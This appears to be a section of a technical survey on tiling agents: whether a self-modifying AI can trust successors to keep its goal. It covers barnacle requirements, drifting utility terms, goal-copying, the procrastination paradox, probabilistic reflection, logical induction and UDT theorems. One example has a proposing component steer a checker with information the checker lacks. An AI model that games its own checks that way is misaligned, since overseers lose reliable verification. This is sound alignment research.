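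## When a trusted successor has a changed goal or fails the shared one

An agent that approves successors by proof can approve one whose goal differs from its own. Suppose the agent wants G and the successor wants G plus an extra requirement, B. Whatever satisfies the successor also satisfies the agent, so the agent's rule allows it to build the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss this case in their 2013 paper and call B a barnacle.

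### Requirements that build up

In the register example, G requires two numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12. Let B be the requirement that the first register hold the smaller number. The pair (2,6) meets both G and B, while (6,2) meets only G. Building a successor with requirement B could be practical, since it would only need to check pairs with the smaller number first, which are about half of the total.

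Assume that the predecessor reasons in a theory one rung above the successor's, so that it can prove the successor's theory sound. It can then argue as follows:

1. The successor acts only if it has proved that its action achieves both G and B.
2. Its theory is sound, so any action it takes does achieve both.
3. Anything that achieves both G and B achieves G.
4. If the successor does nothing, the result is ∅.
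5. Building the successor therefore leads to G or ∅.

The second agent can use the same argument to build a third, whose goal combines G and B with C, the requirement that the first register hold the larger number. No pair of numbers meets both B and C, so the third agent never writes anything.

| Generation | What it wants | Pairs that would satisfy it | What it does if it fills the registers itself |
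|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | (2,6) and (6,2) | Writes either pair |
| 2 | G and B | (2,6) | Writes (2,6) |
| 3 | G, B and C | None | Leaves both registers at 0 |

Both builders followed their rule, and no agent in the line would write a wrong pair and lose $1000. But the third agent will never earn the $20. The rule requires only G or ∅, so under it a successor that always succeeds and one that never does are equally acceptable.

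The second agent can't easily undo the change. To drop B, it would have to build a successor whose only goal is G, and that successor might write (6,2), which fails the second agent's goal. The second agent therefore can't prove that building the successor leads to "G and B" or ∅. It can drop B only if it can prove that the successor will meet B anyway, for example because the successor tries small numbers in the first register before large ones. Otherwise, each generation can add requirements but can't remove them.

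Trust by preference would catch some barnacles. If the second agent could delete C from the third agent's program for free, it would prefer to do so, because the third agent could then earn $20. The first agent would have less reason to delete B from the second agent's program, since the second agent earns $20 anyway. B matters only if something unexpected happens, such as the first register jamming at 6.

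### Why an added term is worse

A barnacle can only stop an agent from doing things its predecessor would have done, while an extra term in a utility function can also make the agent do things its predecessor would have refused to do.

Suppose the first agent values only money, and its successor also values having a 3 in the first register as much as $2000. The successor would rather write (3,5) than (2,6), even though (3,5) earns $1000 less. The first agent would reject this successor if it read the code and foresaw this choice.

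A small term is harder to reject. With a bonus of $5, the successor still writes (2,6), since it values that pair at $20 and (3,5) at −$995. But the predecessor has to accept the successor without predicting its exact actions. Suppose it knows only that the successor acts when it can prove that the result is worth at least $0 by the successor's utility function, and not otherwise. Up to $5 of that value could come from the bonus, so the predecessor can conclude only that the result is worth at least −$5 by the predecessor's utility function. With a barnacle, the successor's guarantee fully meets the predecessor's requirement.

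A predecessor that insists on at least $0 will therefore reject the successor unless the predecessor can prove something more specific. One that considers $5 negligible will accept it. If every later generation does the same and adds another $5 bonus for a 3, the total bonus reaches $1025 after 205 steps. The last agent then values (3,5) at $25 and (2,6) at $20, so it writes (3,5) and loses $1000 of real money, even though each successor's utility function differed from its predecessor's by at most $5. The drift that Tětek and colleagues found also grew over time, but it came from agents that sometimes chose badly, whereas this drift can occur even if every agent chooses perfectly by its own utility function.

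Soares's 2014 design excludes added terms of this kind because the successor's proofs must use its predecessor's utility function. It doesn't exclude barnacles, because a successor can require both such a proof and B.

### Copying the goal or making it permanent

An obvious remedy is to store the goal where nothing can change it and copy it, symbol for symbol, into every successor. A commenter in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the online discussion of the 2013 paper, proposes an AI system with three parts: a thinking algorithm, a decision algorithm and a database of beliefs. The goal is part of the decision algorithm, and only the beliefs can change. If the system came to believe that it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi, it could not do so.

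The commenter points out that this proposal has a flaw, because the goal makes sense only in the context of certain beliefs, and those beliefs can change. For instance, the register agent's permanent memory might hold the text "sum 8, product 12", while another part of the program turns the text into numbers. Suppose an upgrade makes that part read numbers in base 13 instead of base 10. "8" still means eight, but "12" now means fifteen (one thirteen plus two). The agent looks for a sum of eight and a product of fifteen, writes (3,5) and loses $1000. The upgrade has changed the agent's ranking of outcomes without changing the text of its goal.

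An accidental switch to base 13 is unlikely, but a goal about people or health could change in the same way less visibly. The meaning of such a goal depends on how the agent recognizes a person or an illness, which a self-improving agent will probably try to improve. According to the post that opens the discussion, a bad modification could be catastrophic in places such as the code that affects how an agent represents or interprets its goals. Freezing this code too would protect the goal's meaning, but the agent could then never correct a mistake in it.

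Permanent code also doesn't guarantee permanent behavior. Another commenter gives the example of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program it receives as input. The machine's rules never change, but it can run a program that rewrites itself. The first commenter had argued that calculating what a program would do is different from running it, because a running program could alter other things on the same machine. That difference disappears if the agent takes whatever action the calculation outputs, because the simulated program then controls the agent's actions even though nobody has changed the agent's code.

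An agent with a permanent goal G can get the same result as adding B to that goal by building a second machine. It designs the machine to pursue both G and B, hands over control of the registers and switches itself off. Protecting the agent's memory doesn't prevent this, so the designers also need a rule about what the agent may build.

The designers could require everything the agent builds to have exactly the goal G. But this would rule out a pocket calculator, which has no goal, and the fee-seeking machine that writes only correct pairs. They could exempt tools and apply the rule only to successors, but then they would have to say which machines are successors. This is as hard as saying where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins, which was the problem with a separate rule for internal changes. If the designers instead allow any machine whose goal is close enough to G, they have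 to decide what counts as close enough, and barnacles could get in again.

Copying the goal is still worth doing when it is easy. It works well if the successor interprets the goal with the same code as its predecessor and the goal, unlike "the clips I make", doesn't refer to the agent that holds it.

### A good average and a bad choice

A successor or a component can also have the right goal, or at least pass every check on its actions, and still produce bad results. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give an example with a coin. An agent has one part that proposes actions and another that checks them. The designers trust only the checker, which approves any action with a proof that its expected value is at least $20. One available action pays $50 if a fair coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. Its expected value is

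0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30,

so the checker approves it. But the other part has seen the coin, and it proposes the action only when the coin has landed tails. The agent then gets $10 every time it takes the action.

Suppose the agent could always get $20 by doing something else, and the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. An agent that ignored all proposals would earn $2000. This agent takes the $20 on the 50 heads and gets $10 on each of the 50 tails, for a total of $1500. If it had taken the action on heads instead, it would have earned $3500.

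The checker's goal never changed, and its calculation was correct given what it knew. It erred by ignoring the proposal, which was evidence about the coin. If the checker had known how the other part chose its proposals, it would have put the expected value at $10 and refused.

This can't happen in the same way to an agent that requires a proof of G. If true premises prove that an action achieves G, learning more facts can't make the conclusion false. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic. Expected values aren't monotonic, since one more fact can lower a value from $30 to $10. A reply in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives this as the reason separating the part that proposes from the part that checks doesn't work for agents that use expected utility.

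The same problem arises with successors. A predecessor might accept a successor because it takes only actions that the predecessor would value at $20 or more on average. But the successor will know things that the predecessor doesn't, and this knowledge may determine which of those actions it takes.

Fallenstein and Soares's design avoids the simplest version of the problem. The part that proposes actions receives the agent's current observation and must prove that, given that observation, its proposal is at least as good as the fallback plan. If the observation includes the coin, the proof has to use the $10 payoff, and it fails. When the agent builds a successor, it needs the same guarantee for every observation the successor might make, so a good result on heads can't make up for a bad one on tails. A gap remains if the designers wrote the result of the toss into the proposing part's program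 but the observation doesn't include it.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value can mislead an agent even when no part of it is working against the others. Suppose two actions are each worth $20, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be $10 too high or $10 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 3 in 4 chance that at least one estimate is $30. An agent that chooses this way will therefore expect $25 on average but get $20. This is called the optimizer's curse. MIRI's summary of a 2014 report by Yudkowsky describes a similar difficulty for agents that maximize expected utility at each step and then replace themselves with successors. Under one condition the researchers tried, maximizing at every step was not the best policy because of the curse.

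### The procrastination paradox

In the coin example, the checker trusted a part it shouldn't have. A line of agents can also fail to reach a goal they all share when they run the same program and each one trusts the next. Yudkowsky described such a case in 2013 and called it the procrastination paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares present it with an agent whose goal is to press a certain button. It doesn't matter when the agent does this, as long as it happens at some point. At each step the agent can either press the button or do nothing, in which case its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent presses the button unless it can prove that doing nothing will also lead to a press. It reasons as follows:

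1. Suppose the agent doesn't press the button now.
2. At the next step, its next version will either press the button or do nothing.
3. If the next version presses the button, the goal is met.
4. If the next version does nothing, it must have proved that a later version will press the button.
5. Whatever the next version proves is true, so a later version will press the button.
6. Either way, the goal is met, so the agent doesn't need to press the button now.

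The next version reasons in the same way and does nothing, and so does every version after it. The button stays unpressed forever.

Line 5 is the soundness premise, applied to the next version's theory. If every version reasons in the same theory, Löb's theorem already shows that this premise makes the theory inconsistent. But Fallenstein and Soares argue that the paradox can arise even without formal proofs, since the informal argument requires only enough trust in the next version's reasoning. They note that formal versions of the argument have exposed problems in two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, including one by Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities instead of proofs.

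The argument also works for Herreshoff's endless sequence of theories. Let the first version reason in S₀, the next in S₁, and so on. Each theory proves that the next one is sound, so every version can complete line 5 and leave the button alone.

Each of these agents expects the alarm in that sequence to go off one day, leaving a later version with plain Peano arithmetic. That version couldn't prove that its own successor's theory is sound, so it would press the button. But if ZFC is consistent, the alarm never goes off and no version ever has to press it. No observation can prove the agents wrong, because even after a million steps without a press, a later version could still press the button.

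### When running out of trust helps

The paradox doesn't arise on the ladder of theories, where each agent's theory is weaker than its predecessor's. Suppose the first version reasons in T+3. It can prove that leaving the button to the next version is safe, and so can the versions that reason in T+2 and T+1. The fourth version reasons in T and can't prove this about a successor that also reasons in T, so it presses the button and meets the goal. The three-step delay doesn't matter to an agent with this goal.

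An agent that reasons in ZFC can't justify leaving the button to a later version that also reasons in ZFC, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. The lack of trust that stops an agent from making a harmless change to itself also stops it from putting off its task forever. They conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

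This rules out an endless line of agents in which each one reasons correctly, waits whenever it can prove that waiting is safe, and can prove that the next agent's conclusions about goals like this one are true. In such a line, every agent could go through the six steps and do nothing, so the conclusion that a later agent will press the button would be false. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* draws a similar boundary, describing proof-based tiling as fairly well understood as long as the chain in which each agent defers to the next is finite.

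Agents in an endless line can still trust one another about some other goals, such as nobody ever destroying the world. The sequence of true theories that Fallenstein describes allows this. It doesn't support line 5, because no calculation can refute "a later version will press the button" while there are always more versions to come, so an agent in this line can't use the argument to justify waiting. Parametric polymorphism, in which agents prove only that the world is safe for κ steps, also avoids the paradox, but it can't express the goal that someone eventually presses the button.

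Designers could also change the rule so that the agent waits only if waiting is strictly better. The agent would then press the button now, because doing so achieves the goal completely. But the same rule would stop an agent from making changes that are merely harmless, such as moving its program to an equally good computer. It also wouldn't help if the reward for pressing rose slightly at every step, because each version would then have an argument that waiting was strictly better, and again none would press.

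Another option is to make the goal more valuable the sooner the agent achieves it. If a press is worth 1 now and loses 10% of its value with each step, waiting can't be worth more than 0.9. The agent can see this without trusting its next version, so it presses the button immediately. But this changes the goal if the designer doesn't mind when the agent presses the button, and it could lead the agent to rush a task that would go better with more preparation.

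The button can also go unpressed when the line of successors is finite, as it would be for any real machine. The last agent would press it, having nobody to leave it to, but the earlier agents may all wait for that agent, and the line may end sooner than they expect. Suppose the agents prove that the button can wait until step 1,000, using a model of the world in which their computer never fails. If the computer breaks down at step 600, the button will still be unpressed, even though any of the first 600 agents could have pressed it.

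## Trust without proof: probability and expected utility

An agent that assigned even a 1% chance to its computer breaking down would press the button now instead of waiting until step 1,000, because pressing now is certain to meet the goal and waiting has at most a 99% chance of meeting it. Agents that weigh probabilities can act, and rely on a successor, without a proof. But a successor of the same design will act on judgments formed the same way as the predecessor's, so the predecessor still needs some view of how good those judgments are.

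### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Demski and colleagues start from an observation that Stuart Armstrong made in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Let P('φ') be a system's own term for the probability it gives to φ. With a threshold of 99%, the natural counterpart of the theorem would be:

*If the system proves "if P('φ') is at least 99%, then φ", it also proves φ.*

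Armstrong's counterexample uses a contradiction, ⊥. The system proves ¬⊥, so it can show that it gives ¬⊥ a probability very close to 1. It can also prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so it can show that it gives ⊥ a probability below 99%. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the system proves "if P('⊥') is at least 99%, then ⊥". If the counterpart were correct, the system would also have to prove ⊥, which it refutes.

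Armstrong's system can rule out that it assigns a high probability to a contradiction, but the same argument fails for the theory T, which can't rule out that it proves one.

When probabilities replace proofs, Löb's proof breaks down at fact (c), that anything provable is provably provable, because the probabilistic version of (c) needs some slack. An agent that assigns φ a probability of at least 99% can be sure that it assigns φ more than 98.9%, or more than 98.999%, but not that it assigns φ at least 99%. The slack can be arbitrarily small, but the ten-line proof works only if it is zero.

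Suppose A0 writes a pair only if it is at least 99% sure that the pair is a solution, and both agents use the same probabilities. Arithmetic refutes the wrong pair (3,5), so A1 can show that A0 won't be 99% sure of it and therefore won't write it, which A1 could not show before.

However, Armstrong's result only removes a prohibition. An agent may accept some statements of the form "if I am 99% sure of φ, then φ" without a proof of φ, but it would be foolish to accept all of them. Even if its judgment is good, about 1 in 100 of the things it is 99% sure of will be false.

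### What an agent can know about its own probabilities

Armstrong's argument assumes a system that can reason about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that such a system is possible. A language that can't define truth for its own statements can still contain its own probability function, according to an extract from their paper in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

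Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, gives their reflection principle as two formulas. P(φ) is the probability that the agent really gives to φ, and a and b are any two bounds:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

Under the first formula, an agent whose probability for φ lies strictly between two bounds is certain that it lies between them. Under the second, an agent whose probability for φ lies outside a range assigns zero probability to its being inside. So an agent that gives rain a 70% probability can be certain that this probability is within 0.00001 of 70%, but it can never conclude from the principle that the probability is exactly 70%. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one of the researchers compares this to programming, where it is unwise to rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

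The small uncertainty lets the agent handle sentences like Yudkowsky's example, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." An agent that knew its probabilities exactly could not give this sentence a consistent probability. If it gave the sentence less than 30%, it would know that the sentence was true, and if it gave it 30% or more, it would know that the sentence was false. An agent that obeys the reflection principle gives the sentence exactly 30%. It is certain that its probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it assigns a 30% chance to that probability being slightly under 30%.

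Exact self-knowledge leads to a contradiction even if it is limited to certainties. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) takes a minimal theory of self-referring probability and adds the rule that an agent that is certain of something is certain that it is certain. Let λ be the sentence "I am not certain of λ". If the agent were certain of λ, the new rule would make it certain of being certain, and therefore certain that λ is false. It can't be certain of both, so it is not certain of λ. This is what λ states, so the theory has proved λ. But the theory also requires the agent to be certain of whatever the theory proves, so the agent must be certain of λ, which contradicts the earlier result that it is not.

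The 2013 result shows that a suitable P exists but not how to compute one. Yudkowsky says the Löbian obstacle is not resolved until someone has a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

The other drawback is an odd picture of the whole numbers. In the 30% example, the agent gives a 30% chance to its own probability being under 30%, but it is certain that any gap is smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. Such a gap can exist only if there are "whole numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, as in what logicians call nonstandard models of arithmetic. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every P that obeys the principle puts all of its probability on such models. Such an agent could be sure that someone will press the button at some step, even if nobody presses it at any step with an ordinary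 number. This fits the problem that the procrastination paradox exposed in Christiano's approach.

The reflection principle is also about the agent's current beliefs, and it doesn't make them a reason to believe anything else. If the agent could learn that it gives Yudkowsky's sentence a probability of at least 30%, it would conclude that the sentence was false and lower that probability to zero. Total trust, the condition Herrmann and colleagues use, would require the probability to be at least 30% after this discovery.

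### Trusting tomorrow's beliefs

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues developed logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements while a slower process works through the proofs. The probabilities act as prices in a market where simple programs buy and sell bets on the statements. The method sets the prices so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

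*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes how a logical inductor handles a sentence like Yudkowsky's. Imagine that a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this same claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim will be true, your probability should drop, and if you become confident that it will be false, your probability should rise. It ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below. A logical inductor also learns to keep its probability this close to the threshold.

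Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that an inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. The theorem uses a soft threshold. For a probability p and a small width δ, let w be a weight that depends on the inductor's later probability for φ. The weight is 0 if the later probability is p or less, 1 if it is p + δ or more, and rises in a straight line in between. Let E be the inductor's present expectation. In the long run,

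E(w × [φ is true]) ≥ p × E(w),

where [φ is true] is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. With p = 90% and δ = 2%, a later probability of 91% gets a weight of one half. Roughly, the inductor thinks: "If I learned that I was going to be more than 90% sure of φ, I would already be at least 90% sure."

This is a soft version of total trust, in which the trusted agent is the same reasoner on a later day. The softness handles the scanner example, where the later probability is so close to 80% that, for a threshold of 80%, the weight and both sides of the inequality are almost zero. With a sharp threshold, a probability even slightly above 80% would get full weight, and the theorem would fail.

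The trust develops because of the market. If today's price for φ were regularly lower than the price the inductor expected later, a program could keep making money by buying today and selling later. The inductor eventually has to remove any such pattern that an efficient program can exploit.

The theorem's weak point is that it holds only "eventually", as the number of days grows without limit, so an inductor can be badly wrong on any particular day. Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also covers only beliefs, not goals.

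### Decisions an agent would have committed to

Demski and colleagues turn from beliefs to decisions, asking when an agent would prefer to modify its own later choices. They study agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

The standard illustration is called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a commitment to pay is worth

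0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

Most agents update on what they see, so after heads they refuse to pay, since the $10 is now a pure loss. If such an agent could rewrite itself before the flip, it would become one that pays, so its design doesn't tile. A UDT agent pays even after heads and has no need to rewrite itself.

The theory has two versions. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, picking the one with the highest expected utility. In UDT 1.0, the agent considers one observation at a time and picks the response with the highest expected utility. In both versions, the agent uses the probabilities it had before it observed anything.

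In this model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to make particular choices in other situations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same but changes nothing. For example, a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to.

Theorem 1 shows that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming Policy Fairness, which means that the environment responds to what the agent does and not to how the agent arrives at it. In any policy that includes self-modifications, each one can be replaced with its look-alike, with the agent making of its own accord the choices that the modification would have forced. The new policy has the same outward behavior, so by Policy Fairness it is worth exactly as much.

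The proof is short, but Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice in advance, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. They also think powerful agents can't realistically work this way, because such agents have to do some new thinking in each situation, which is the point of the Vingean principle.

UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a green or red button, then choose again with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability q to pressing red the other time, green is worth $10 × (1 − q) and red is worth $5 × q, so red looks better when q is above 2/3. If it presses red both times, it gets $5 instead of $10, so it would gain by forcing its other choice to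 be green.

Theorem 2 rules this out by assuming Policy Coordination. If a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good when judged separately. With Policy Fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this theorem either, since the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

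### The third theorem, line by line

Theorem 3 has the agent reason about how it will decide. Suppose the agent acts on Monday and again on Tuesday. On Monday it can take a self-modifying action m, which forces it to take action r on Tuesday. The look-alike of m is m̂. An "ordinary" action is one that isn't self-modifying. Two abbreviations keep the proof short:

- V(a) is the expected utility if the agent does a on Monday.
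- W(a, c) is the expected utility if it does a on Monday and c on Tuesday.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V(m) = W(m̂, r) | Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness |
| 2 | ≤ the highest W(a, r) for any ordinary a | m̂ is an ordinary action. |
| 3 | ≤ the highest W(a, c) for any ordinary a and any c | r is one of the possible choices of c. |
| 4 | ≤ the highest expected utility for any ordinary a on Monday, if on Tuesday the agent takes the Tuesday half of the best pair | Faith in Joint Argmax |
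| 5 | = the same, if on Tuesday it takes whichever action looks best by itself | Action Coordination |
| 6 | = the highest V(a) for any ordinary a | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

Limited Self-Modification means that m changes exactly one other choice and can't force a further modification. Fine-Grained Fairness means that rewiring oneself to do r is worth the same as faking the rewiring and doing r anyway. Together they imply line 1.

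Lines 2 and 3 follow from the meaning of "highest". Before line 4, each Tuesday action is a specific one, such as writing (2,6). In line 4, the agent has only a description of the action, "the Tuesday half of the best pair". An argmax is the option with the highest value. Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that the agent expects the described action to yield at least the value of the best pair.

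Under the Action Coordination assumption, the agent is certain that the Tuesday action that looks best by itself belongs to the best pair, which excludes the trap with the red button. Finally, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that on Tuesday it will take whichever action looks best. Conditioning on this doesn't change its beliefs, so the agent can drop the condition.

V(m) is therefore no higher than the value of the best ordinary action. Even if the register agent could rewire itself on Monday to write (2,6) on Tuesday, it would gain nothing over waiting until Tuesday to choose. Demski and colleagues call the theorem Vingean because the agent doesn't need to know whether it will write (2,6) or (6,2).

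### The theorem takes the goal as given

The agent uses the same utility function in all six lines. It judges Monday's options by this function and, under Knowledge of Decision Procedure, also chooses by it on Tuesday.

Suppose instead that the agent foresees that a fault will make it want a product of 15 on Tuesday. Knowledge of Decision Procedure no longer holds, since the agent won't choose the action that looks best by Monday's standard. It expects to write (3,5) and lose $1000. Rewiring itself to write (2,6) is worth $20, so it strictly prefers to modify itself. Theorem 3 therefore assumes that an agent has the same goal on both days and shows that such an agent has no reason to overrule itself, but doesn't show that an agent's goal will stay the same.

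The model can't really represent a change of goal, because a self-modifying action forces only one choice, while a new utility function could affect every later choice. The theorem also allows ties, so the agent might rewire itself to write (6,2) when it would otherwise have written (2,6).

Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe and expect to relax them considerably, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

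### Faith in Joint Argmax

The assumption behind line 4 requires a lot of self-knowledge. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", because the agent may not know its future actions but must estimate their quality as well as if it did.

Suppose the agent has ten actions available on Tuesday. A full calculation would show that one has an expected utility of $20 and the rest $5 each. On Monday the agent hasn't finished the calculation, and it expects about $14 from "whichever action turns out best". That estimate is reasonable, but it violates the assumption, which requires at least $20. If the agent then considered a modification that forced it to take the $20 action, the modification would look $6 better than leaving Tuesday's choice open, and the agent would modify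 itself.

The assumption sets no upper limit on what an agent expects from its later choices, so an agent that expected $30 would satisfy it. Overconfidence makes an agent less inclined to modify itself. The agent with the optimizer's curse, which expected $25 from a choice worth $20, would overestimate its own later choices by $5. An agent can therefore trust itself in the theorem's sense even if its judgment is unreliable.

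Demski and colleagues see another weakness, which is that lines 4 and 5 contain expectations about what other expectations will be, so the agent needs probabilities that can refer to themselves. They suggest using Christiano's framework, although it isn't practical to compute.

That framework also leaves a gap. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives an example with the sentence G, "I give G a probability less than 10%." Action A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always pays $5. The agent gives G 10%, so A ought to be worth $9. But the reflection principle allows the agent to be certain that it will choose B. The principle puts no useful limit on what the agent expects from an action it is certain not to take, so the agent can believe that G would probably be true if it chose A. It then values A at less than $5 and chooses B, just as it expected. The proof of Theorem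 3 compares many actions that the agent won't take, so it depends on the agent having sensible beliefs about them.

### An error that doesn't grow

A working note from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption. The note is unsigned, but Eduard Kapelko very probably wrote it. It is on the website of a mathematics PhD student called Ed, who lists a paper on cyclic ablation as a project, and Kapelko wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

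Kapelko lets the agent underestimate the Tuesday half of the best pair by up to ε. Line 4 then has an extra "+ ε". Lines 5 and 6 are equalities, so the error passes through them unchanged:

V(m) ≤ (the highest V(a) for any ordinary a) + ε.

In the example with ten actions, ε is $6, so the agent might prefer a modification by at most $6. If Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure hold only approximately, the total error is ε plus the error from each.

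Kapelko's limit is compatible with the exponential growth that Tětek and colleagues found, though it sounds more reassuring. It covers one modification of one choice, while their result covers an agent that may have modified itself many times.

An agent that always underestimates itself by $6 would still have a reason to modify itself, so Kapelko also shows how the error can shrink. The agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and tests hypotheses of the form "take these two actions and you will earn at least this much". Under the note's conditions, its average error approaches zero.

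An agent's average error can approach zero even if the errors never stop. Suppose the agent is off by $6 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and exactly right in all the others. Its average error is 60 cents over the first 100 rounds and 6 cents over the first 10,000. This is fine for a decision that comes up 10,000 times, but it doesn't help much if the agent has to decide on an irreversible modification in round 9.

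The note also keeps an assumption called branch independence, which means that what the agent does on Monday gives it no evidence about what it will do on Tuesday. Kapelko shows what can go wrong without this assumption. Suppose Monday's action x is worth 0.9 with one Tuesday action and 0.2 with another, and action y is worth 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two. Action x is better whichever Tuesday action the agent takes. But if the agent believes that x goes with the second Tuesday action and y with the first, it values x at 0.2 and y at 0.8, and chooses y.

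Kapelko offers two ways to do without branch independence. One is to consider only cases where the agent's actual choice on Monday is the best one whatever it does on Tuesday. The agent can learn to check this itself, but these cases may not include the best policy overall.

The other way is for the agent to commit to keep trying every pair of ordinary actions, but more and more rarely, so that it learns from experience what each pair is worth. It never has to carry out an irreversible modification, because it can use the look-alike and make the forced choice anyway. Exploration was a problem in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, where the argument relied on the agent always taking the best action. In Kapelko's version, exploration becomes so rare that it doesn't affect the average.

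The register agent would still have to write (3,5) occasionally and lose $1000, and no agent could explore an action that destroyed the world. The method also assumes that each pair of actions keeps earning the same average amount. That is doubtful for a self-improving agent, since each generation may face decisions that no earlier one has faced. Kapelko notes that an agent that makes only one decision can't use this method.

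### From soundness to self-knowledge

Faith in Joint Argmax serves much the same purpose as the soundness premise in the 2013 argument. Each lets an agent rely on a judgment it hasn't seen, and the rest of each proof is fairly routine. The 2025 theorems therefore leave the trust problem unsolved, because they shift it to an assumption about self-knowledge.

The probabilistic approach is still better than the proof-based one. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving its own soundness, however carefully anyone builds the agent. But no known theorem rules out an agent that estimates its future choices well, and an agent whose estimates are slightly off is only slightly inclined to modify itself. Demski has said he lost interest in the proof-based approach for similar reasons. He thinks results about probabilities can be strong enough, and that their solutions look less suspicious.

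No one has yet described a realistic agent that satisfies the assumptions. Logical induction seems the natural source of self-knowledge, but it fits badly with UDT because a UDT agent acts on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities are close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses its later thinking whenever that helps.

They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased and the agent first sees some practice flips. If Omega asks what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. The same policy calculation gives both answers. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how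 to get this behavior when the new information comes from thinking longer instead of watching a coin.

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, grew out of Garrabrant's idea that separate instances of a UDT agent could communicate, according to Demski's (2025) *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*. The earlier theorems treat self-modification as a special kind of action that is certain to work. In the new paper, any action may disrupt the agent's own computation, and the agent estimates the probability of this. In a project update at the start of 2026, Demski called this an incremental improvement. He also hoped for a theory of concepts that could handle changes in how an agent describes the world. The theorems need something like this to cover goals, because the symbols in a utility function can change meaning even if the symbols themselves stay the same.

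All these results concern an agent that uses a single set of probabilities to judge both its present options and its later choices. A builder and its successor may each have their own set. Kapelko lists this case as an open question, because the proof uses one set of estimates to compare the value of modifying a choice with the value of leaving it alone. Kapelko suggests that the predecessor could pass on the questions its successor has to get right, along with a commitment to get them right, without trying to predict what the successor will do.

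## How much assurance an agent needs before it builds a successor

An agent that relies on probabilities can build a successor without being certain that the successor will serve its goal. But if every generation accepts a small risk, the risks add up, so each generation has to be safer if the agent expects a longer line of successors.

### How small risks add up

Let p be the chance that a step goes wrong, meaning that the new agent doesn't serve the goal the line started with. Suppose the steps are independent and nobody repairs a failure. The chance that the line still serves the goal after n steps is then

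(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of steps | Risk at each step | Confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 37% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 99% |

Confidence can fall this far even if no goal ever changes. Suppose a register agent starts a line of 100 generations with a 1% risk at each step, and by luck every agent in the line wants a sum of 8 and a product of 12. Beforehand, the first agent could be only 37% confident of this, and rightly so, since about 63 in every 100 such lines would fail. Löb's theorem doesn't cause this loss of trust, and starting with a stronger theory wouldn't prevent it.

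### Shared causes and fresh checks

The steps may be far from independent. Suppose the same design tool produces ten successors, and the only danger is a 1% chance that the tool has a fault that corrupts every goal it copies. Each step has a 1% risk of failure, but the risks don't add up, because the tool either corrupts the goal at the first step or copies it correctly all ten times. The chance that all ten steps succeed is therefore 99%, compared with about 90% if the steps were independent.

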